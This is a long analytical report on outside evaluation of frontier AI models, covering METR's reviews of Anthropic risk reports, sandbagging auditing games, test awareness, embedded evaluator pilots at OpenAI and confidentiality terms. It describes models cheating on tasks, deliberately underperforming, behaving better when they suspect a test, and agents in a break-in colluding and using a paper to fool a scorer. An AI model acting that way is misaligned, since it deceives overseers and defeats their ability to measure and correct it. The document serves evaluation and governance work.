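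The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much harder question. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of work with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The two groups exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

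Neither side changed its estimate much, and at the end the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only 1 point. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%, so part of their disagreement was about how soon those effects would come.

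This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes discussion will settle the largest questions about AI. Safety predictions about a particular model are more like the dispute over income, because they cover months instead of a century and the two sides can often find a test on which they expect different results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a safety claim together with an outside challenge to it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued mainly that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

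METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of questions and revisions. METR read an unredacted draft and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was useful because such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. METR found the problem without recalculating anything, by asking about something Anthropic had not examined closely enough.

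METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument. It argued that the model might be able to conceal a motive with very little reasoning, even if it was bad at complicated deception. The model might also recognise that it was being tested without writing this down, which would make the tests of its goals less reliable. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

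The next round concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the overall conclusion, but it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR had found 19 cheating attempts by the model and 5 by its predecessor, although it had not measured the two in quite the same way. It also objected that Anthropic had not specified, in falsifiable terms, which abilities sabotage would require. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew this objection, another significant one and six minor ones. It published both versions of the review, so readers can see what changed.

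METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that nobody could have had when deciding whether to release the model.

The third round, in May 2026, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

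METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five employees counted as seeing more risk had never directly given that answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without strong pressure, the follow-up was biased, because contacting only the people who saw more risk could reduce their number but not increase it. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of METR's own evaluations and the model's months in public use.

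By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The change may have had more to do with newer models than with METR's criticism. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive internal data by then, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the most useful evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

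METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's main conclusion while rejecting parts of the argument for it. Anthropic may have been right, but METR started from Anthropic's draft each time, so it was deciding whether to reject an estimate it had already read. The agreement would be more informative if METR had reached a similar estimate before seeing Anthropic's.

### A procedure for informative disagreement

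Suppose a developer predicts that its new model will almost never tamper with its monitoring. An evaluator doubts this because the model may have recognised the tests. They could handle the disagreement in four steps:

1. Each side seals a prediction. Before seeing the other's analysis, both give a third party their estimate of how many tampering attempts the model would make in 1,000 sessions if it did not suspect a test. Say the developer writes 1 and the evaluator writes 20. METR wanted a similar safeguard in 2025, when it asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

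2. Specialists from both sides exchange evidence in private. They correct plain mistakes and may revise their estimates before executives, customers or regulators join in, which the warhead contest did not allow. The sealed estimates stay on record, so nobody can later pass off a negotiated figure as two independent ones. Siegfried Hecker alleged that something like this happened with the estimates of pit life.

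3. They name a crucial test, one on which they expect different results. Researchers could try to suppress the model's recognition of tests by altering its internal activity, and then run the 1,000 sessions. Seventeen attempts would be practically impossible if the developer were right, and six would suggest that both sides were wrong. They should also agree beforehand on what would invalidate the test, such as signs that the model still suspected one. This will often be the hardest step. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify.

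4. They record any disagreement that remains. Each dissenter writes down a current estimate and the reasons for it, and the final report includes the statement unedited. Changes of mind go on the record too. Anthropic would then have reported that eleven employees answered "unlikely" from the start, four did so after a follow-up, and one never gave a direct answer.

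## How limits on model access cap what outsiders can find

Two sides can agree on a crucial test and still be unable to run it. For example, researchers have to alter a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, which an outsider who can only send the model questions cannot do. An outsider's findings therefore depend on access, time and computing power as well as skill.

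### Eight kinds of access

AI auditors distinguish black-box access, which shows them only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box access, which lets them look inside it. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that a rigorous evaluation should establish why a model behaves as it does, and that this requires white-box techniques. The distinction is too coarse for a frontier model, because much of the useful evidence lies in the model's training history and its behavior in deployment.

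| Access to | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The public interface | Send tasks and read the answers, with all safeguards in place |
| A version without safeguards | See what the model can do when it doesn't refuse and no filter stops it |
| Raw chain of thought | Read the full reasoning, including signs of cheating or of suspicion that this is a test |
| Further training | Train the model on a task and see how much better it gets |
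| Weights (the numerical settings) and internal activity | Measure and alter what happens inside the network |
| Earlier checkpoints | Find out when a behaviour appeared, and whether it disappeared before release |
| Training data | Find out what training rewarded |
| Records of internal use | See what the model did on real work with real permissions |

An outsider can have one of these kinds of access without the ones above it. For example, a developer could open its records of internal use without handing over the weights. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had remote access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding tool and written answers to a questionnaire. This was enough for METR to catch the model cheating, but not to find out what in its training had encouraged the cheating.

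Earlier checkpoints matter most if a model is scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo argues for studying whole training runs on the grounds that a scheming model must meet two conditions to escape detection. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything flagrant under effective supervision, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out how it would act in other circumstances. A model might acquire the goal before it meets these conditions, and a checkpoint from that period could expose it. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. Nobody has yet caught a model scheming in this full sense outside an experiment, so it isn't known how well studying earlier checkpoints would work.

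An evaluator can test checkpoints by sending the developer a fixed set of tests and getting the transcripts back. This requires no direct access, but it makes it hard to follow up on odd results. With direct access, the evaluator can query the checkpoints and adjust its tests based on the results. Either kind of testing can run during training, so it need not delay a release.

Even with access to every checkpoint, an evaluator sees how the model behaves only on the evaluator's own tasks. Deceptive behaviour would be more worrying if it had also occurred on the training tasks, because training might then have rewarded it repeatedly, but only the training records can show whether it occurred there. Apollo suggests a partial solution that protects the developer's secrets. The evaluator writes instructions for an AI grader, and the developer runs the grader over its data and returns the scores.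 The evaluator would still need to see some of the raw data to check whether the grader worked, and would have to trust the developer to run it properly.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

If a model solves a problem in a test, it can solve that problem. If it fails, someone with better tools or more patience may still get it to succeed. Let *s* be the best score an evaluator gets with access *a*, time *t* and computing budget *b*, and let *S* be the best the model could do under any conditions. Then

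*s*(*a*, *t*, *b*) ≤ *S*.

More access, time or computing can raise *s*. An evaluator's elicitation ceiling is the value of *s* once the evaluator has used all the access, time and computing it could get. Nobody knows how far *S* lies above that ceiling.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator who spends $1,000 on computing per task gets it to 40%. If every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points, an attacker who spends $100,000 per task will reach 60%. The evaluator's 40% was correct but understated the danger. It would have been more useful to report scores at several budgets and note that they were still rising, as they were in UK AISI's hacking test.

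Time limits have a similar effect. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than with the earlier o1. METR expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores. Before a release, some outside evaluators have had no access, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix bugs in those tests and run them again. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that Apollo, METR and the American government's CAISI all lack the time and access needed for rigorous testing.

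The inequality holds only if the successes are genuine. Sol's cheating could earn it credit for tasks it had not really done, so METR did not trust its own estimates of the model's time horizon. Evaluators can therefore use access to the chain of thought to lower scores as well as raise them.

How much access outside evaluators need depends on who will use the model. Most customers can use a closed model only with its safeguards on, so an evaluator with an unguarded version can already get more out of it than they can. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a fair test has to include retraining, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. Internal use is the hardest case because developers run many copies of their newest models on their own computers for long periods. An outsider with a small budget is in effect testing a weaker system than the one the developer's staff use.

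### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may also score badly on a test because it is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. A sandbagging model could pass as too weak to be dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether auditors could catch it. Most of the researchers worked at UK AISI, and the others were at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

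In an auditing game, one team builds models with a known flaw and a second team has to find the flaw without knowing how the first team trained them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others organised a game in which teams with different kinds of access looked for a model's hidden objective. Taylor and colleagues later added honest models as decoys, so their auditors could fail by flagging an honest model as well as by missing a flawed one.

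The red team of three or four people trained five models for the main game. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, to show that the model still had the ability. The other three models had to score within 5 points of their originals. The red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

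The blue team, another three or four people, audited the models. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they got one model out of five right. In the second phase, without knowing their first-phase results, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two out of five right, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

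The results differed a good deal between methods:

- Reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked in an easier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. These methods failed in the main game, after the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model.
- Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also set them off.
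- Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tests, or training a model not to refuse requests, did not.

The training also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less if the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do, because the score after training measures that better whether or not the model had been holding back. An evaluator without permission to train the models could easily have accepted the low scores as genuine.

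Taylor and colleagues cautioned that this result may not generalize. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, so the models didn't give themselves away by reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged without being directly trained to might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about what it was doing, or harder, because it might resist being trained out of it. One blue team and ten models, counting the trial game, are also too few to give an error rate. The tests all had clear right answers, but for the most dangerous abilities, an evaluator may not have correct answers to train on, or may not want to write them.

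### When the model suspects a test

Tests of what a model tends to do can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Hobbhahn describes models that looked for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *p* of sessions. It misbehaves at rate *r*₁ when it suspects one and at rate *r*₂ when it doesn't. The evaluator observes

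*p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₂.

If the model suspects a test in 90% of sessions and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20 per 1,000 of the rest, the evaluator will see about 2 cases per 1,000 sessions. More time and computing power can't correct this underestimate by themselves. Running a hundred times as many sessions would give a very precise estimate of 2, when the number that matters is 20, the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test.

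Every outside tester has to invent tasks and build the surroundings for them, and either may look artificial. Testers could ask the developer for a copy of its working environment, but Charnock and colleagues point out that such a copy would be hard for an outsider to verify and that the developer's real systems change constantly.

The available remedies all need deeper access. An evaluator with the raw chain of thought can set aside sessions in which the model mentions a test, though it will miss suspicions the model doesn't put into words. In the o3 experiment described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), removing such thoughts nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, but researchers had to edit the reasoning as well as read it. Records of internal use avoid much of the difficulty, because the model was doing real work at the time. The developer's own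 staff can try all of these remedies, but even they may lose the first if competition pushes developers towards models that don't reason in readable language, as IAPS warns it could.

### The final checkpoint and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has let outsiders test some early checkpoints since GPT-4, but still as preparation for release. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the developer's monitors and procedures as on the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

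The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first two. It happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had kept in-house. The agents also had impossible tasks, a shared store of software packages and more than a thousand other agents to collude with. A test of one agent at a time on a finished product would have included none of these conditions. Apollo is surely right that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack.

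It is less clear that evaluators inside the company would have caught it. OpenAI's own staff had full access and still took days to realise that their agents were responsible. But several researchers there knew that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An outsider who had spoken freely with them in June might well have asked what thousands of agents would do with such a board. Test transcripts from a released model would not have prompted that question, however many there were, so an assessor's freedom to talk to staff may be as useful as access to another set of model weights.

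### The September pledges

Embedded assessment is the main attempt to increase what outsiders can find. In September 2026, according to Apollo Research, the leaders of frontier companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host them. Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

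The phrase "employee-like" is vague, because employees of a large company don't all see the same things. Charnock and colleagues propose more specifically that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on keeping models to their developers' intentions. Evaluators would also get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Requiring the developer to explain seems right, since an evaluator often can't show that a document is relevant before reading it.

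Several of the researchers work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, and their paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. OpenAI's first pilots, which it announced in November, fall short of the recommended answers on most of them:

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What OpenAI's pilots offer |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment | Mainly alignment, with a test of monitoring agreed in outline |
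| How do they gather information? | Through the systems, staff and documents open to comparable employees | Through selected models and records, and for some evaluators approved staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | In a first round, with more possible later |
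| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, settled beforehand | Separate agreements; Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Reports on the individual pilots, with restrictions |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To a senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | For Transluce, to OpenAI executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

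The recommendations are demanding for a practice that began in March, and the paper accepts periodic reviews as an interim step. Continuous presence matters because models and monitors change so often that an assessor who leaves in January can't tell whether a repair still works in June.

Some of the developers' concerns about secrecy are reasons to embed evaluators on site. Remote testing sends access keys over the internet, and thieves can steal them, as METR discovered in March 2026. An embedded evaluator can work on the developer's devices in a locked room, and the developer can check what leaves the room. European Central Bank inspectors already work similarly, with secure offices and read-only access to a bank's systems.

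Other concerns are harder to remove. Evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, or come across something embarrassing or legally awkward. Hosting them also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because an assessment that could not find anything unwelcome would reassure nobody. They also admit that voluntary assessments could expose the more conscientious developers to legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

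### What OpenAI granted

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of what three of the organisations would get, and Transluce published its own terms:

- For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones, and relevant training data and test results. It also promised records of changes made to training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, computing power and conversations with researchers.
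- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can question the relevant checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see the monitoring records for the run. It can also run its own elicitation experiments.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can review selected alignment tests, a large number of past transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and can use some of its own tools.
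- Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models, chiefly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

This is much more access than METR had when it tested Sol. Between them, the four organisations were to get nearly every kind of access an outsider might want, including training records that earlier evaluators lacked. The words "selected" and "relevant" weaken the arrangement because OpenAI does the selecting. It may do so in good faith and still leave out something important, as happened with the first transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

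Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad the pilots were happening and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but thought the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling its promises under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's commitment.

The rules on assessors' conversations with staff drew some of the sharpest criticism. NPR reported that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots". An employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it if the company has to hear about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more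 people and request official statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI says it gives assessors access according to what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors could get deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models" that the company's researchers have. Restricting people to what they need is ordinary security practice, and it makes sense for a company that criminals and foreign governments want to steal from. But it is hard to decide what an assessor needs. An assessor can list the necessary records in advance when checking a known claim, but not when looking for a problem that nobody has noticed, which is where an outsider would be most valuable.

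### Apollo's dispute over scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly arguing about their agreement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and objected to what Chen saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. In a memo, Nightingale judged the access insufficient for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to assess, and smaller than what OpenAI had announced.

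EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo entered the pilot having already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Chen referred to initial access, and OpenAI's announcement described only a first stage, so the company may intend to widen the scope later. Apollo may also be right that this is all it has been offered so far. Each has a reason to present the facts its own way, since Apollo wants more access and OpenAI wants credit for openness. But delay hurts Apollo more, because it has only four months.

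If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Apollo could do only a small part of its planned assessment of four claims. The first claim is that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, and finding no such incentive in one part of training wouldn't rule it out in the others. Apollo could test checkpoints from that one part for signs of subversion and check whether their reasoning was readable. It could say almost nothing about the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence is in the records of that use.

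OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can therefore report when it can't assess a claim, so readers don't assume that it looked and found nothing.

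## Confidentiality terms and the publication of unwelcome findings

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows it to tell the public what it was unable to examine, but other terms determine how much it can publish about what it did examine. Most evaluators who see a developer's private information accept such terms, which matter most when a finding is unwelcome.

### Terms that shape a public report

The developer usually reads a report before publication, but its power over the text varies. OpenAI had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could have blocked the whole post. Transluce and Apollo have better terms. OpenAI can ask them to redact particular passages, and Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest. Advance review also helps readers, because evaluators make factual mistakes and the developer's engineers are well placed to notice them.

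A second term delays publication while the developer makes repairs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors provide for this. The practice comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a security flaw in a program typically tells the maker privately and publishes after a set period, often 90 days. Delay protects users if the finding is something an attacker could use, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. It is harder to justify if the finding is that a safety case rests on a bad argument, because attackers gain little from learning that and the developer may keep relying on the argument. The delay also needs a fixed end, or the developer can postpone an unwelcome report indefinitely.

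Some agreements bar publication on whole subjects. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal model, so under these terms Transluce could not have published what it learned from testing that model. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish an account of those agents' behaviour, though by then the attack was public knowledge. A ban that expired when OpenAI released or retired the model would still protect unannounced products.

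Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI attests to the information, meaning that it formally confirms it, or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

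This rule has a fair basis, since one engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. An attested statement is also worth more than a remark, because the company has to stand behind it. But that obligation gives the company's lawyers a reason to refuse. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) discusses a suit by eight state attorneys general who allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The allegations are untested, but a company facing such suits will be careful about what it confirms in writing.

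### Apollo's and Transluce's terms compared

The two organisations published their terms within days of each other in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's at length.

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Planned publications | Two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability | One report on OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| What OpenAI may ask to remove | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
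| What the evaluator may say about removals | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| What it will disclose about access | Questions it could not assess | Requests it made, and which ones OpenAI approved or declined |
| Internal use | The second report is to cover it | No published results about internal-only models |

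Apollo's rule against removing a finding because it is unfavourable is the most valuable entry in the table. Transluce's wording is looser. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside OpenAI is non-public until the evaluator publishes it, so a company that read Transluce's clause literally could ask to remove nearly all of it. Transluce could at least tell readers that this had happened.

Apollo's protection also has a gap, because OpenAI can leave a conclusion in place but ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgement. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards this way, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone's private judgement to settle much. For instance, developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well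 on those benchmarks. Other researchers would need to see the underlying evidence to test that explanation.

Anthropic announced its own terms with METR in October 2026. According to Neely, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk assessments and can require redactions only in categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which is a useful addition because a redaction can be unreasonable even if it leaves the conclusion intact. Neely is concerned that Anthropic decides what falls into the categories. Anthropic also offers these terms only at its deepest level of access, and evaluators who do narrower investigations do not have the same freedom to publish.

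### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some things out of a report. A sentence about a training method could save a rival months of work. A precise description of a flaw in a monitoring system could help an intruder, or a later model trained on that description. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a published paper about their test when planning how to fool its scorer. Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a working method for getting a model to give instructions for a biological weapon.

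Evaluators also need confidentiality, because a developer that knows the test questions could train its model on them, even by accident, and the scores would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, treats the confidentiality of both sides as a single "mutual privacy problem" and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to run a private test on a private model. These methods could reduce how much each side has to reveal during the test, but people would still have to decide what to publish afterwards.

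These reasons mostly justify removing a method or a number, and rarely the conclusion. When METR reported that one setting could undermine Anthropic's monitoring, readers learned that the monitoring was fragile but not how to break it. An evaluator could similarly report that it got past a safeguard, how long this took and how serious the result was, while keeping the prompt private. If just knowing that a flaw exists would help an attacker, a short delay is better than never publishing the finding.

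### What a clean report is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds 70% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have a serious flaw and 700 are sound. The evaluator finds the flaw in 210 models and misses it in 90.

If the evaluator publishes everything, 790 models get a clean report, and 90 of those have the flaw. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 90/790, or about 11%.

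Now suppose the developer silently omits 80% of the adverse findings from the public report. Readers see 42 findings but not the other 168. Of the 958 reports that now appear clean, 258 (about 27%) concern flawed models. The evaluator is as good as before, but its clean report is now almost useless to anyone outside the developer.

The developer could still be allowed to withhold those findings but required to announce that it had done so. The 168 reports would then carry a notice, and a model whose report had no notice would again have an 11% chance of being flawed. If the developer evaded the duty one time in ten, about 17 more flawed models would have clean reports, and the chance would be 13%. Even with imperfect compliance, a duty to announce would therefore restore most of the information lost when findings are withheld without notice, without requiring anyone to reveal a secret.

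Innocent redactions weaken the signal. Developers will also remove trade secrets from reports that contain no adverse finding, and if the notice mentions only that something is missing, readers can't tell the two cases apart. The table assumes that all 168 withheld findings lead to a notice, and varies how many of the 790 other reports carry the same notice:

| Share of other reports with the same notice | Chance of a serious flaw, given a notice |
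|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| Half | 38% |
| All | 27% |

If every report carries a notice that something was redacted, the notice does not help readers identify the redactions that matter. It has to be specific enough that most harmless redactions do not trigger it. Apollo and Transluce can achieve this if they use their right to say that a restriction affected their conclusions, since removing a product name would not affect them. They should also say when a redaction did *not* affect their conclusions. Otherwise readers will have to guess whether an evaluator that made no comment had no objection or chose not to voice one.

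The 80% in this example is an assumption, and no public evidence shows the real rate. The rate may be far lower under Apollo's terms, which forbid OpenAI from withholding findings for being unfavourable. The example also assumes that readers know an evaluation took place. If a developer could cancel an unannounced evaluation after seeing an early draft, there would be no report to attach a notice to. OpenAI and the evaluators announced the November pilots before reporting any results, and Apollo listed the four claims it would assess, so people will notice if a report is missing or omits a claim.

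California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) allows developers to redact their mandatory safety publications to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The same rule would suit evaluators' reports, and the five-year requirement would let an investigator check these descriptions against the original information.

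### Who settles a dispute over a redaction

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, they first raise it with OpenAI's contact person for the pilot. Transluce can then appeal to OpenAI's executives or to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee's role matters most for internal-only models, because it may be the only body outside OpenAI's management that learns of a problem with one.

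The Foundation is the non-profit that controls the company, so its committee is further from product decisions than the executives are, but not by much. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. Kolter chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025, which should help, because a committee led by someone without a seat on the company's board can act more freely than those numbers suggest.

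Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to respond to Transluce or the public. The directors of the weapons laboratories have to summarise their red teams' findings for people outside the laboratory. A comparable rule for OpenAI could, without revealing technical secrets, require the committee to publish how many serious findings it had received and whether management had acted on them.

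The evaluator's other remedy is to complain publicly, as Apollo Research did in the dispute over scope. Apollo calls its right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, an evaluator would have had to keep quiet or risk a breach of contract.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Wang was a programme manager.

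OpenAI said the three people it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. It did not give the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

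The three researchers dispute this. In a letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also said the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on Wang's request to remove it.

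The public evidence can't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have legal reasons to say little about individual cases. But Korbak's account, if accurate, describes a serious problem, because employees whose duties include talking to an evaluator need to know in advance what they can't discuss.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or narrow outsiders' access. The work with METR continued, and OpenAI included METR in the November pilots, but the fear about access looks better founded. In a post that NPR quoted, Korbak said auditors need employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

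Other employees may become more cautious whichever side is right, because they saw a colleague who dealt with METR lose a job and heard conflicting explanations. In the earlier example, if this caution lowered the evaluator's chance of finding a flaw from 70% to 50%, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would rise from 11% to 18%, even if the evaluator published everything it found. Readers would not see a redaction notice for the missing information, because the evaluator would never have had it.

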